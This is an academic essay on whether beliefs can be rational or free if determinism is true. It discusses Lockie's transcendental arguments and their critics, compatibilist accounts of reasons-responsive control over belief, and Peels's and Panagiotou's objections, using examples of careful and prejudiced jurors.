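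Determinism does not imply that people never believe things because of their evidence, since a person's grasp of her evidence can be one of the earlier states that determine what she believes later. How mental states can have any effects if physical states already account for everything that happens is a real puzzle. But the puzzle arises whether or not the physical laws are deterministic, so it gives no special reason to worry about determinism.

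Lockie makes a similar argument, which Stephen Kearns summarises in *Free Will and Epistemology*, a review of Lockie's book. For a determinist's belief to be justified, something that justifies it must help to determine it. But if determinism is true, the Big Bang and the laws of nature entirely determined her belief, and nothing that could justify any belief existed at the time of the Big Bang. Kearns replies that "entirely determined" is ambiguous. The early universe may have been enough to cause the careful juror's belief without being its only cause. Her understanding of the fingerprint evidence was a later cause in the same chain. The chain that led to the prejudiced juror's belief ran through the defendant's address instead, so the two beliefs still have different bases.

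Someone might object that the careful juror's reasons are not really hers, since she did not make herself into a person who responds to fingerprints. Epicurus may have meant something like this. In another passage, he says that the determinist assumes, when he argues, that his opponent is responsible for talking nonsense. The Greek phrase translated as "responsible" means "because of himself".

Some sceptics about free will do demand this sort of ownership for moral responsibility. They say, for example, that a child soldier who fights willingly is not truly responsible, because he is not the source of the commitments that lead him to fight. The same could be said of any adult, who is not the source of whatever produced his commitments, so no one can meet the demand. Chevarie-Cossette argues that rational belief requires much less. Chief Inspector Japp cannot rationally conclude from an earring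 in the room that the killer is a woman if he doesn't believe the earring is there. He has to make the evidence his own, but he can do that by noticing the earring. Foundationalists hold that a chain of reasons can end in something that needs no further reason, and coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another. Neither view requires Japp to have created his own powers of observation.

### Lockie's argument from duty

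Lockie's main argument relies on intellectual duties. It belongs to a type that philosophers call transcendental arguments, which try to show that an opponent must presuppose the very thing she denies. Zanetti (2019), in *Determinism and Judgment*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise, and so nobody can reason otherwise.
2. A person can be unjustified only if she was able to reason otherwise.
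3. So if determinism is true, nobody is ever unjustified.
4. If nobody is ever unjustified, nobody is ever justified.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing anything, including determinism.

"Justified" is used here in the deontological sense, where the duties are a person's intellectual duties as she sees them. Lockie calls this view internalist because it judges her by how she guides her thinking from her own point of view. Externalist views, such as reliabilism, allow justification to depend on facts she may not know. Without the deontological sense, there would be little reason to accept step 2, since a reliabilist will call the juror with the lesion unjustified whether or not the juror could have reasoned otherwise.

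Lockie agrees with Alston that people have no direct control over their beliefs, so he applies duties to inquiry instead. These duties all derive from the duty to aim at truth and avoid error. He describes a lazy, vain detective who seals a murder scene too late, contaminates the DNA samples and barely studies the witness statements, but sincerely believes that a certain suspect did it. Lockie thinks the detective is unjustified because of how he conducted the inquiry, even if the last stage of forming the belief was wholly involuntary. Lockie cites psychological research on attention, planning and self-monitoring as evidence that people control enough of their thinking for such duties to apply.

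Lockie thinks there is more than one kind of justification, so he can accept that the juror who slept through the alibi witness may still have had strong evidence. He uses externalism to explain knowledge and reserves the deontological conception for rationality. This makes his view more plausible, but it also lets the determinist fall back on externalist justification.

Step 1 depends on an argument like van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which compatibilists can resist in several ways. Chevarie-Cossette therefore takes the real target to be hard determinists, who accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will. They cannot use the compatibilists' replies, so they have to explain how beliefs can be rational without free will.

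Step 2 depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If being unjustified means having failed in a duty, the principle implies that an unjustified person must have been able to do her duty. The hard determinist could reject the principle, at least for belief. Chevarie-Cossette considers Jennifer Carr's example of a man in a tinfoil hat who can't stop believing obvious contradictions. The man still seems irrational. People also seem to have other duties they can't fulfill. A dean who misses a faculty meeting because he has just been in a car accident has an excellent excuse, but he still had a professional obligation to attend.

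Perhaps, then, the rules of rational belief are like professional rules or rules of etiquette, and only moral duties require ability. Chevarie-Cossette is reluctant to accept this, because being connected with the truth seems valuable in itself and following etiquette does not. He concludes that a free will sceptic must either allow that people could have done otherwise or entirely give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", and he thinks both options have significant drawbacks. His reason for treating moral and intellectual duties alike is not decisive, because health is also valuable in itself, and people can be unhealthy even when they could have done nothing about it.

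### Does justification require the ability to go wrong?

Elzein and Pernu grant, for the sake of argument, that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise and that "ought" implies "can", but they argue that Lockie's conclusion still does not follow.

Take the careful juror again. If determinism is true, she could not have reached a different verdict, so by "ought" implies "can" it is false that she ought to have reached a different one. She can happily agree, since she never claimed to be justified in believing the defendant innocent. Lockie needs to show that she is unjustified in the belief she does hold. To get that result, Elzein and Pernu say, he would need a further principle, that "ought" implies "able not to". The argument would then run like this:

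1. If determinism is true, the careful juror could not have avoided concluding that the defendant is guilty.
2. A person ought to reach a conclusion only if she is able not to reach it.
3. So it is false that she ought to have concluded that he is guilty.
4. A person has an adequate rational basis for a conclusion only if she ought to reach it.
5. So she has no adequate rational basis for concluding that he is guilty.

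The same result would follow if duties required responsibility and responsibility required the ability to do otherwise. Elzein and Pernu think both arguments fail. "Ought" implies "can" is attractive because it seems unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it is not unreasonable to demand what someone cannot help doing. Suppose you are unable to hold your hand in a flame for five minutes. You still ought not to, because it would injure you. It would also be very strange if your belief that 1 + 1 = 2 lost its justification because you could not doubt it.

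They use the example of a five-year-old to argue against the route through responsibility. Her parents tell her that she ought not to touch a live wire, and they are right even if she is too young to be responsible for touching it. If she works out that 5 × 5 = 25, she ought to believe it because the mathematics supports it, even though nobody would blame her for getting it wrong.

Some philosophers accept a requirement like the one Lockie would need. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" should also accept that it implies "able not to". Panagiotou argues that normative reasons apply only to agents who have access to alternative possibilities. But the case of 1 + 1 = 2 is hard to reconcile with either view. A reason to believe something comes from the evidence for it, and the evidence is the same whether or not the believer could have ignored it.

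Lockie supports step 4 differently, by appealing to contrast. He says that someone who could not understand what it means for something not to be red could not use the word "red" either, and that a determinist who gives up "unjustified" similarly loses "justified". Elzein and Pernu reply that a concept can be intelligible even if nothing falls under it. A determinist can imagine a world in which people are able to reason otherwise and sometimes fail in their duties, which is enough for her to understand what "unjustified" means. They add that the contrast that matters for justification is between strong and weak evidence, which people can tell apart even if they could not have believed anything else.

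Chevarie-Cossette offers a better defence of step 4. He agrees that a person can rationally believe 2 + 2 = 4 without being able to disbelieve it, but his argument is about rationality in general. We don't call toddlers irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to them. If nobody were ever irrational, the natural explanation would be that these norms apply to nobody, and then nobody would be rational either. The only alternative is that the norms do apply to people but nobody ever violates them, which he thinks could happen only in an ideal world.

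A hard determinist can give the odd reply that people have a duty to follow the evidence only when they are able to. The careful juror was able to, since she did, so she had the duty and fulfilled it. The prejudiced juror was not able to, so she had no such duty. On this view nobody ever violates an intellectual duty, yet nobody has to be a saint, because the duties lapse whenever people are going to reason badly. Chevarie-Cossette dismisses as abstruse the idea that people are obliged to do only what they in fact do. It is a poor account of duty, because it leaves no duties that could be used to criticise anyone. But it isn't contradictory, and it lets the careful juror's belief be justified.

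Epicurus's fragment is about whether a determinist can criticise an opponent, not whether her own beliefs are justified. A hard determinist who accepts that "ought" implies "can" cannot say that someone who denies determinism ought to have reasoned better. She can still say that his argument is bad and hope that pointing this out will change his mind, since hearing an objection may be one of the causes that determine what he believes next.

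### Can a determinist do without duties?

Suppose Lockie is right about every step, so nobody in a deterministic world is justified in the deontological sense. Zanetti asks why this should trouble a determinist, who never believed in the freedom that epistemic duties require. The determinist can say that her belief is justified because she has good evidence for it, or because she formed it by a reliable process. Lockie doesn't think the deontological sense of justification is the only one, so he can't reject this reply on the ground that it is.

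Zanetti concludes that Lockie also needs the premise that anyone who judges determinism to be true is thereby committed to the existence of intellectual duties. Lockie seems to rely on this premise when he discusses the proposal to eliminate duties from epistemology, writing that "the last 'ought' is the ought that urges us to eliminate itself". Whoever makes the proposal is presumably claiming that we ought to adopt it.

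To check the premise, Zanetti proposes a test. Judging one thing commits a person to another if she could not rationally make the judgment while denying the other thing or having no view about it. He applies the test to the detective, who says that the suspect did it:

| Could the detective rationally add this? | Zanetti's answer |
|---|---|
| "I have no evidence for it." | No |
| "I wasn't careful in my investigation." | No, because he would then have to doubt his evidence |
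| "I was careful, but I had no duty to be." | Yes |
| "I have good evidence, but I have no duty to believe it." | Yes |

So a person who makes a judgment is committed to its being correct and to having good evidence for it, but not to having any duty. This also explains why a determinist seems to recommend her view to others. She presents it as true and well supported, but need not claim that anyone is obliged to accept it. Lockie could not rely on a duty to believe determinism anyway, because he thinks people lack the control over belief that such a duty would require.

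That leaves the basic duty to aim at truth. Inquiring into determinism may not commit someone to this duty. Zanetti compares inquiry with archery. An archer can aim at the centre of the target, and think that hitting it would be a success, without believing she is obliged to aim there. The comparison is imperfect because archery is optional, whereas jurors do seem obliged to try to find out the truth. But jurors have that obligation because of what they owe the defendant, while a philosopher could inquire into determinism out of curiosity alone.

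Reliabilists reject Lockie's premise for the simpler reason that a deterministic process can be as reliable as any other. A reader commenting on *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, Lockie's blog post about the book, pointed out that a calculator needs no special freedom to get its sums right. The example shows only that determinism is compatible with accuracy, because a calculator has no beliefs to justify. Reliabilism also does not guarantee that determinists are justified. If philosophical argument is an unreliable way to find out whether determinism is true, then a belief in determinism formed that way is unjustified, and so is a belief in free will.

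Lockie (2019), in *Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology*, responds to this kind of objection. He concedes that his argument is superficially easy to resist, since an opponent can adopt a notion of justification that does not involve duties. But he doubts that such a notion could serve every purpose a notion of justification must serve. He himself uses reliability and other externalist notions alongside duties. His target is someone who replaces duties with these notions completely, even when defending the replacement. Lockie thinks that in defending it she will have to ask how she ought to reason about the question, or else she will have stopped talking about justification.

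Lockie finds some support in Alvin Goldman's 1967 paper on the causal theory of knowledge. Goldman thought that whether someone knows something is partly a question about causes, but that how to analyse knowledge is not. Lockie suspects that Goldman limited his theory in this way because he sensed that it could not be used to justify itself. He thinks Paul Churchland was much too casual in proposing to abandon ordinary concepts such as belief and rationality. Churchland said that we need only construct a new framework "and move in", but Lockie replies that nobody has shown that people could live within such a framework.

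It is fair to demand this of anyone who wants to get rid of every "ought" in epistemology, but it is less clear that a determinist has to want that. She can still use the word to mean that a belief fits the evidence, as long as she does not take it to imply the ability to do otherwise. Lockie anticipates this reply and asks whether an "ought" without "can" would be a genuine duty. Perhaps it would not, but Zanetti argues that the determinist doesn't need a genuine duty. Lockie had seen only the abstracts of the other papers when he wrote the preface, so it does not address Zanetti's test.

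Koszkało (2024), in *Robert Lockie's Transcendental Arguments against Determinism*, also finds the arguments ineffective. Koszkało objects that Lockie recasts the externalist's reasoning as a claim about duty without showing that it has to take that form. An externalist can say "the evidence indicates that justification does not depend on duty" without adding that anyone has a duty to believe it.

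### False, or only impossible to defend?

Even if Lockie's argument worked, it would not show that determinism is false. Chevarie-Cossette illustrates this with an imaginary student named Tommy. One day Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, and his believing it makes it false. Another day he comes to believe that he will not acquire any justified beliefs that day. This might be true, but if it is, he is not justified in believing it. On Lockie's argument, determinism would be like this second belief. It could be true, but if it were, nobody could be justified in believing it.

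Kearns objects that all of Lockie's transcendental arguments show at most what would follow if determinism were true, for instance that nobody would be justified in believing it. To conclude that determinism is false, Lockie would have to add the premise that somebody is justified in the sense that requires the ability to reason otherwise. A hard determinist will deny this premise because it assumes the freedom she rejects, but she can still accept that the careful juror has good evidence. According to Zanetti, Lockie's own conclusion is that people must presuppose that they are free when they act and believe.

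Suppose someone accepts only that determinism cannot be defended. What she should do next depends on whether she thinks determinists could have any reasons for their view. If they could have none, she should not be a determinist. Chevarie-Cossette argues elsewhere that it is self-defeating to believe something one knows to be either false or unsupported by reasons. Replying that determinism might be true anyway would not help much, because the arguments for it were what made it worth taking seriously. But she can give up determinism without accepting free will. If determinism is true, Lockie's argument also removes the justification for believing in free will, so she cannot use the argument to show that this belief is the justified one. The reasonable response would be to suspend judgment. In *The Aristotelian Prescription*, Bardon (2005) similarly criticises attempts to refute sceptics by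 showing that they defeat themselves. He argues that such attempts do not shift the burden of proof, and so do not entitle anyone to the belief that the sceptic was questioning.

If determinists lack justification only in the deontological sense, they may still have good evidence. Zanetti thinks this would be a problem for Lockie's side. Arguing that people cannot help presupposing an external world may help against a sceptic who says only that there is no evidence for one. It helps much less against someone who claims to have evidence that there isn't one, and determinists claim to have evidence against free will. People might then be unable to stop presupposing that they are free while having good reason to think they are not.

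Lockie's conclusion covers all ordinary beliefs too, so if the same person is unsure whether determinism is true, she must be equally unsure whether the careful juror, or anyone else, is justified in the deontological sense. She can still see that the careful juror's belief has a better basis than the prejudiced juror's without settling that question.

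## Can a belief be both determined and free?

Doxastic compatibilism is the view that a belief can be free even if earlier events determined it ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). A doxastic compatibilist can accept that the past and the laws of nature determined what the careful juror would believe about the burglary, and still think the belief was free because it came about in the right way. Descartes may have held a view of this kind, since he thought that people assent freely even to what they perceive too clearly to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that compatibilism explains how he could call all assent voluntary without implying that people can believe whatever they like.

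Alston's argument that people lack control over their beliefs relied on a strict requirement for control. As Perrine points out in *Strong Internalism, Doxastic Involuntarism, and the Costs of Compatibilism*, Alston thought we control an attitude only if we could decide, in exactly the same circumstances, either to have it or not to have it. Compatibilists reject this requirement for actions, and doxastic compatibilists reject it for beliefs too, so they need another account of control.

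### Control without alternatives

Perrine and Matthias Steup, the leading doxastic compatibilist, both favour an account that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for actions. Fischer (2010) introduces it in *Precis of My Way* with two cars. He steers the first car right, but could have steered it left. He also steers the second car right, unaware of a steering fault that would have made it go right even if he had tried to go another way. Because he doesn't try, the fault plays no part in the turn. Fischer says he has "guidance control" of both cars, but has "regulative control", which includes the power to make the car go a different way, only of the first.

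The driver of the second car could still have tried to turn left. Harry Frankfurt removed this alternative too, by imagining someone who monitors a person's brain and will intervene if she shows any inclination to choose differently. If she never does, the monitor does nothing and she chooses in the ordinary way. Fischer concludes that she is responsible for her choice, although she had no real alternative. He allows that determinism might undermine responsibility for some other reason, but he has examined several and found none convincing. He also thinks our status as responsible agents should not depend on whether the laws of nature turn out to involve probabilities of 99% or 100%.

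If Fischer is right, responsibility depends on the process that actually led to a choice, which he calls its "mechanism". He asks what the same mechanism would have produced if the person's reasons had been different. This question makes sense even in a deterministic world, because determinism only rules out different outcomes of the same trial. A trial in which the fingerprint was someone else's would be a different trial, so we can still ask what the careful juror would have believed in it.

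### Applying the theory to the jurors

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions in detail:

1. The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons. There must be a range of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she recognises this. The situations must also form an understandable pattern.
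2. The mechanism must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. There must be at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason.
3. The mechanism must be the person's own.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the need for a pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose she would recognise that $5 million is too much to pay, but not that $6 million is. Without some explanation for this, she does not seem responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza require reactivity in only one situation because they think a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any of them.

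Fischer and Ravizza require some of the reasons a person can recognise to be moral ones, but for belief the relevant reasons are evidence. The careful juror's mechanism is her way of weighing what she hears in court, so we keep that fixed and change what she hears. If an expert had testified that the print belonged to the window cleaner, and the defendant had produced receipts for the goods, she would have recognised that she no longer had good reason to think him guilty. The pattern of reasons she recognises is understandable too, since if a receipt for one item would persuade her, receipts for all of them would as well. Her mechanism is reactive if, in at least one of these imaginary trials, she stops believing in his guilt because of the new evidence, as she plainly would.

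The third condition deals with manipulation. Someone could use hypnosis to give a person a new way of thinking that responds well to reasons, but Fischer denies that it would be her own. He thinks a mechanism becomes a person's own partly through what she believes about herself. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza defend the claim that nobody is morally responsible unless she sees herself as responsible. They discuss Alfred Mele's character Phil, who becomes a hard determinist and decides that moral responsibility is a useful myth. They compare Phil to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken, and conclude that resentment and respect are not appropriate responses to what Phil does.

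The requirement about how people see themselves seems wrong for belief. Phil may have become a hard determinist by weighing the arguments carefully, and it would be odd if accepting their conclusion meant he no longer had to defend it. A doxastic compatibilist could drop this requirement and keep the rule against manipulation. The careful juror meets both conditions, since nobody tampered with her thinking and she expects the other jurors to ask what she makes of the evidence.

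The juror with the lesion fails the first two conditions, because the lesion would have produced the same belief whatever anyone said in court. The prejudiced juror's case depends on how we describe her mechanism. If the mechanism is judging people by their address, no evidence about fingerprints would have affected her belief. If it is her usual way of making up her mind about people, it may work well whenever the defendant comes from somewhere else. Fischer relies on intuition to tell when two mechanisms are the same, and says only that we have such intuitions about clear cases.

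In Todd and Tognazzini's main example, a man named Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise that yours is. His mechanism seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's tests, because they allow some lapses in receptivity. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. Todd and Tognazzini suggest that a person must also be able to recognise the sufficient reason that is actually present. If so, we can fairly blame the prejudiced juror only if she could have seen that she had no good reason to think *this* man guilty, however well she judges other defendants.

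Mele objected that weak reactivity is too weak. His character Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left home for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so his mechanism is weakly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, but they would not blame him. A juror who would give up her belief only if the real burglar confessed in front of her might similarly be responsible for it but deserve little blame.

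Perrine gives a simpler test for belief. A person's belief is reasons-responsive if, in nearby possible situations, she tends to hold it if and only if her reasons as a whole support it. Perrine believes that he has hands, for example, but he would stop believing it if he woke up with bandages at his elbows and nothing beyond them. The prejudiced juror fails this test, since she would have thought the defendant guilty even if the evidence had pointed to innocence. If answerability requires this kind of control, she is not answerable for her belief, and neither is anyone else who would have ignored the evidence whatever it was. Fischer and Ravizza's theory can avoid this result, because a mechanism can be capable of responding to reasons even when it fails to. Their theory is therefore more suitable than Perrine's test for a compatibilist who wants to criticise bad beliefs, though it is harder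 to apply.

### Steup's argument from action to belief

Steup generally does not argue that compatibilism is true. He argues that *if* determined actions can be free, so can determined beliefs, because beliefs meet the conditions that compatibilists set for free action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers several popular conditions and thinks most beliefs meet them all. The careful juror's belief gives an idea of how:

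| Proposed condition for freedom | How her belief could meet it |
|---|---|
| Attitudes such as respect and resentment are fitting responses to it | Another juror respects her for following the evidence |
| It fits with her attitudes about her own attitudes | On reflection, she is content to hold the belief |
| It is at least weakly intentional | She set out to decide whether the man was guilty, and this is her answer |
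| A reasons-responsive process caused it | Different evidence would have led her to a different belief |

Steup calls it "chauvinism" to insist that only a response to *practical* reasons, such as the reward for doing something, can make a person free. The careful juror responds to the fingerprint much as a shopper responds to a price, so Steup thinks it would be arbitrary to count only the shopper as free.

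Some compatibilist theories support his argument better than others. Perrine notes that some theories count an action as free only if the agent's desires caused it. Few beliefs come from a desire to have them, so these theories would count few beliefs as free. Reasons-responsiveness theories count many more as free, including beliefs from perception, memory and testimony. They also fit how epistemologists already separate good sources of belief from bad ones, such as bias and neurosis.

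Steup thinks any adequate form of compatibilism must count perception and reasoning, unlike mental illness, as good causes of belief. Margaret Schmitt objected that this proves too much. People's eyes normally get their colour from a properly functioning process too, but nobody controls their eye colour. She also pointed out that even eye colour responds to reasons if "reason" just means "cause", as it does when we say that a volcanic eruption was the reason for a forest fire.

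Perrine replies that the relevant reasons are considerations that count in favour of something. The fingerprint counts in favour of believing the defendant is guilty, whereas parents' genes cause a child's brown eyes without counting in favour of them. This answers the objection about eye colour if Steup means reasons in this sense and does not rely on the mere proper functioning of the body.

The claim that beliefs are intentional is harder to defend. Steup compares beliefs formed without deliberation to brushing one's teeth, which people do intentionally without thinking about it. Booth notes that Steup takes beliefs to be *epistemically* intentional, not intentional in the practical sense. But Booth points out that an attitude might respond to reasons without being intentional in any sense. Fear seems to be like this. Someone who learns that a spider is harmless may stop being afraid of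 it, but not intentionally.

Feldman raised a different worry, that if people lack voluntary control over their intentions, then even an intentional belief might not be voluntary. Steup replied that many apparently voluntary actions would then be involuntary too. This is a good reply, but it helps only if beliefs are intentional.

### The driver who cannot run anyone over

Sharon Ryan (2003) challenges Alston's reasoning more directly with an example. She imagines driving past a mother and child who are walking down the road. She asks herself whether to run them over, immediately decides not to, and drives on. She could not have brought herself to hit them, even for a million dollars, yet she acts freely when she drives on. Ryan concludes that someone who can't believe that the sky is green, whatever the reward, may be just as free in disbelieving it.

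The example shows that a person can be free even when she can't bring herself to do something. But the driver would hit the pedestrians if she decided to, whereas someone who decided to believe that the sky was green would still not believe it. Perrine, following Steup, answers that a person can't even begin to decide to believe something so obviously false. He contrasts this person with a prisoner who decides to leave his cell and finds the door locked.

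That isn't entirely convincing, because a person who badly wanted Alston's $500,000,000 could resolve to acquire the belief, try hard, and fail, rather like the prisoner. So Ryan gives a good reason not to conclude that we lack freedom just because evidence compels belief, but she does not show that we can control our beliefs by deciding to, as we control cars.

### Belief and intention

McHugh models free belief on free intention instead of free action, so his account does not require that people can form beliefs by deciding to. On his view, a voluntary action must respond both to the agent's intentions and to her reasons, including practical ones. Someone can raise her arm because she intended to, and can do it for a prize, but she cannot form a belief in either way.

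But she cannot form an intention in that way either, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates. Suppose someone offers you a large reward if you intend, today, to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you briefly ill. You get the reward for intending to drink it, even if you never do. You know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a strong reason not to, so it seems that you cannot intend to drink it. Yet it still makes sense to condemn a woman's intention to poison her neighbour, even if a bus knocks her down on the way to buy the poison.

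McHugh argues that voluntary control over intentions would make people less free. If people could form an intention just to win a prize for having it, they could end up committed to actions they saw no reason to perform. He makes a parallel argument about belief. Judging that something is so means trying to get at the truth. Booth quotes McHugh's conclusion that free belief therefore need not respond to reasons unrelated to truth. A juror who could make herself believe the defendant was guilty in exchange for a bribe would have an extra power, but she would be less able to make up her mind about what happened.

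Booth challenged compatibilists either to explain how beliefs can be intentional or to give a principled reason for calling beliefs that meet their criteria *free*. McHugh takes the second option, comparing beliefs with intentions. A critic could reply that only actions are free, so McHugh has compared one unfree attitude with another. But people criticise one another's intentions directly, not just the resulting actions. If that criticism requires freedom, then intentions must be free, and McHugh's comparison is useful. If it doesn't, people might be answerable for their beliefs even if those beliefs aren't free.

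### Peels's believers who cannot influence their beliefs

Peels (2014), in *Against Doxastic Compatibilism*, grants that people's beliefs respond to reasons but denies that this is enough for responsibility. He thinks compatibilists' examples seem persuasive only because the people in them can influence what they believe. He therefore imagines creatures who form roughly the same beliefs as we do from the same experiences but have no influence over them. They cannot gather evidence, improve their thinking or work on their intellectual virtues. Peels expects us to agree that these creatures are not responsible for what they believe.

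Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs*, agree that the creatures might not be responsible, but for a different reason. A thermostat also reacts differently to different inputs, but they argue that a believer responds to reasons in the relevant sense only if she thinks of her beliefs as responses to reasons. On their view, a person who holds a belief for reasons exercises this kind of control, even though she cannot change the belief at will. They take Peels's creatures to lack it.

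Peels could reply by stipulating that his creatures do understand their reasons. One of them on the jury might then think about the fingerprint and explain why it convinces her. If she can also ask herself whether she has overlooked anything, she has some influence over her beliefs, and if she can't, it is doubtful that she understands her reasons as the careful juror does. So it is difficult to imagine someone who fully responds to reasons but has no influence over her beliefs. Peels's example still shows that responding to inputs is not enough, so a compatibilist who offers only Perrine's simple test needs to add to it.

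On Peels's account, a person is responsible for a belief only if she could have avoided it by acting differently. If a prime minister should have known about a fraud, for example, that is because he could have ordered an investigation. Kalis and Schaubroeck ask why this makes him responsible for his belief and not just for failing to order the investigation. They add that if he had ordered orange juice instead of coffee that morning, he might have come across proof of the fraud by accident, but nobody would say that he should therefore have known. Peels can answer the juice example, because his account refers to *obligations* to influence our beliefs, and a prime minister has no obligation to order juice. But his account does not explain why the responsibility extends from the action to the belief.

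Kalis and Schaubroeck's case of Holocaust deniers is harder for Peels. We blame deniers mainly for refusing to accept the evidence, not for failing to look for it, since they may have seen plenty. Peels could say that they should have improved their thinking earlier, but that seems to describe a different fault. The prejudiced juror is similar, because she had the relevant evidence in front of her throughout the trial and the most natural criticism of her is that she ignored it.

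Peels's account also implies that people are not responsible for believing something self-evident, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, if nothing they could have done would have stopped them believing it. He accepts this because he distinguishes responsibility, in his sense, from justification. Whether this is a problem depends on what responsibility involves. Nobody deserves praise for knowing that 2 + 2 = 4, but anyone who believes it can reasonably be asked why, and many people could give a good answer.

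### Believing against one's own judgment

In *Freedom and (theoretical) Reason* (2015), Schmitt offers another reason to doubt that responsiveness to reasons makes belief voluntary, namely that epistemic akrasia is impossible. Akrasia is acting against one's judgment of what is best, as when someone lights a cigarette while thinking she shouldn't. Epistemic akrasia would be believing something while judging that the evidence does not support it.

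The difference matters because a smoker who has judged that she should not smoke still has to decide whether to smoke. If epistemic akrasia is impossible, the careful juror has nothing left to decide once she judges that the evidence shows the defendant is guilty. In action, receptivity often occurs without reactivity, since people often recognise a good reason and fail to act on it. In belief, this would almost never happen, and it would be harder to see what role the will plays.

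A compatibilist can reply that akrasia is a failure of control. If the careful juror could conclude that the evidence cleared the defendant and still believe that he was guilty, she would have less control over her belief. The juror with the lesion might even be in this position, since she could perhaps admit that she had no evidence and remain convinced. If so, epistemic akrasia is possible after all, and it shows that her belief is not free. Schmitt's objection therefore works best against Steup's claim that beliefs are voluntary, a claim McHugh has already given up.

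### Can compatibilists borrow Frankfurt's examples?

Ben Bayer (2009), in *The elusiveness of doxastic compatibilism*, argues that Steup's proposal fails, mostly on its own terms. He tries to improve it with Fischer and Ravizza's moderate reasons-responsiveness, but thinks that even the refined version faces counterexamples. He also thinks it has less support than compatibilism about action, partly because convincing Frankfurt-style examples are much harder to find for belief.

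Suppose a neurosurgeon has put a device in the careful juror's brain that would make her believe the defendant is guilty if she began to doubt it. She never doubts it, and the device does nothing. Her belief seems as reasonable as it would be without the device. But the case gives no reason to change their minds to people who already thought that ordinary beliefs were not free. Frankfurt could start from an ordinary wrongdoer whom nearly everyone already considers responsible, and then show that removing his alternatives made no difference. Fewer people agree that ordinary believers have the control that responsibility requires.

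This weakens Steup's position without refuting it. People commonly hold one another answerable for beliefs, so a compatibilist can start from there and argue that the idle device changes nothing. The argument would show that answerability does not require alternatives, but someone who thinks answerability requires no control at all could accept it too. Bayer himself prefers a libertarian account of free belief and recommends it to internalists who care about epistemic responsibility.

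### Perrine's problem for internalists

Perrine thinks reasons-responsive compatibilism offers a good reply to Alston, but one that some internalists cannot use. Strong internalists hold that what a person ought to believe depends *only* on facts she can access through introspection or reflection. This view appeals to people who want advice they can follow from their own point of view. The advice to "believe whatever comes from a reliable source" may not help someone who asks what to believe now, because she may not know which of her sources are reliable.

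In Perrine's example, Julius is watching a screen that flashes simple shapes. It flashes a square, the shape seems to him to be a square, and he believes that it is one. He has no reason to doubt this, so on one popular internalist principle he ought to believe it. But without his knowing it, his mind has stopped responding to reasons. He would have believed that he saw a square even if the shape had seemed to him to be a circle. According to reasons-responsive compatibilism, he therefore does not control the belief, so if duties require control, it is false that he ought to hold it. Yet everything he can access is the same as it would be for someone whose mind was working properly.

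Internalists could point out that Julius remembers his past judgments of shapes as accurate. But Perrine replies that a person can have such memories after losing the ability to judge shapes accurately, just as someone's memories of a reliable car do not guarantee that it still works. Perrine also thinks it would not help to require that Julius base his belief on how the shape looks, since he could do this and still be unresponsive in other situations. Someone might in principle be able to tell by introspection whether her own mind is responsive, but psychological research suggests that people have little access to how they form beliefs.

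A more promising reply separates two questions. Whether any duties apply to Julius's belief could depend on whether his mind responds to reasons, while what those duties require could depend only on what he can access. Perrine calls this the hybrid position. He admits that it avoids his objection but argues that it gives up the main attraction of strong internalism, because Julius still can't tell from his own point of view whether he ought to have the belief.

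This consequence seems acceptable. People can use advice even if they can't first check whether they are able to follow it. Perrine's argument also doesn't show that reasons-responsive beliefs are unfree. A reliabilist could accept everything he says about Julius, and so could a compatibilist who thinks responsibility requires control but isn't committed to internalism.

### Freedom without voluntariness

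Schmitt's point about akrasia and Booth's point about intention both suggest that forming a belief is not much like raising an arm. If freedom just means voluntary control, these points count against free belief. But the toxin puzzle gives a good reason to reject that definition, since people cannot form intentions for just any reward and still seem free when they form them. Steup's charge of chauvinism is therefore fair against someone who thinks responding to evidence could never make a person free, but not against someone who only denies that belief is voluntary.

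Peels's creatures and Tony raise a problem for freedom itself, because they suggest that a process can respond to reasons in general without giving a person the control that responsibility requires. A compatibilist can answer that the believer must also understand her reasons as reasons and have been able to recognise the ones that mattered in the particular case. The careful juror did recognise them, so she meets both requirements even if determinism is true. But to say that the prejudiced juror meets the second, the compatibilist has to explain how the juror could have recognised reasons that the past had already ensured she would ignore.

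## Must a believer be able to believe otherwise, or only to believe well?

In a deterministic world, the careful juror had the ability to conform, since she used it, but not the ability to believe otherwise. The prejudiced juror seems to have had neither ability.

Harry Frankfurt drew the same distinction for actions. He pointed out that "ought" implies "can" concerns a person's ability to do what she ought to do, whereas the principle of alternative possibilities concerns her ability to do something else. A person whose only option is to do her duty can still do it, and Frankfurt thought she could earn moral credit for that.

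### Can there be a duty that nobody could violate?

Panagiotou (2020), in *A rationalist argument for libertarian free will*, argues that duties require both abilities. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A genuine duty is one that a person could violate.
2. A person can violate a duty only if it applies to her.
3. Suppose that duties apply only to people who are able to fulfil them, and that nobody is ever able to do anything except what she actually does. Then a duty applies only to people who are going to fulfil it.
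4. So nobody could violate a duty.
5. So there are no genuine duties.

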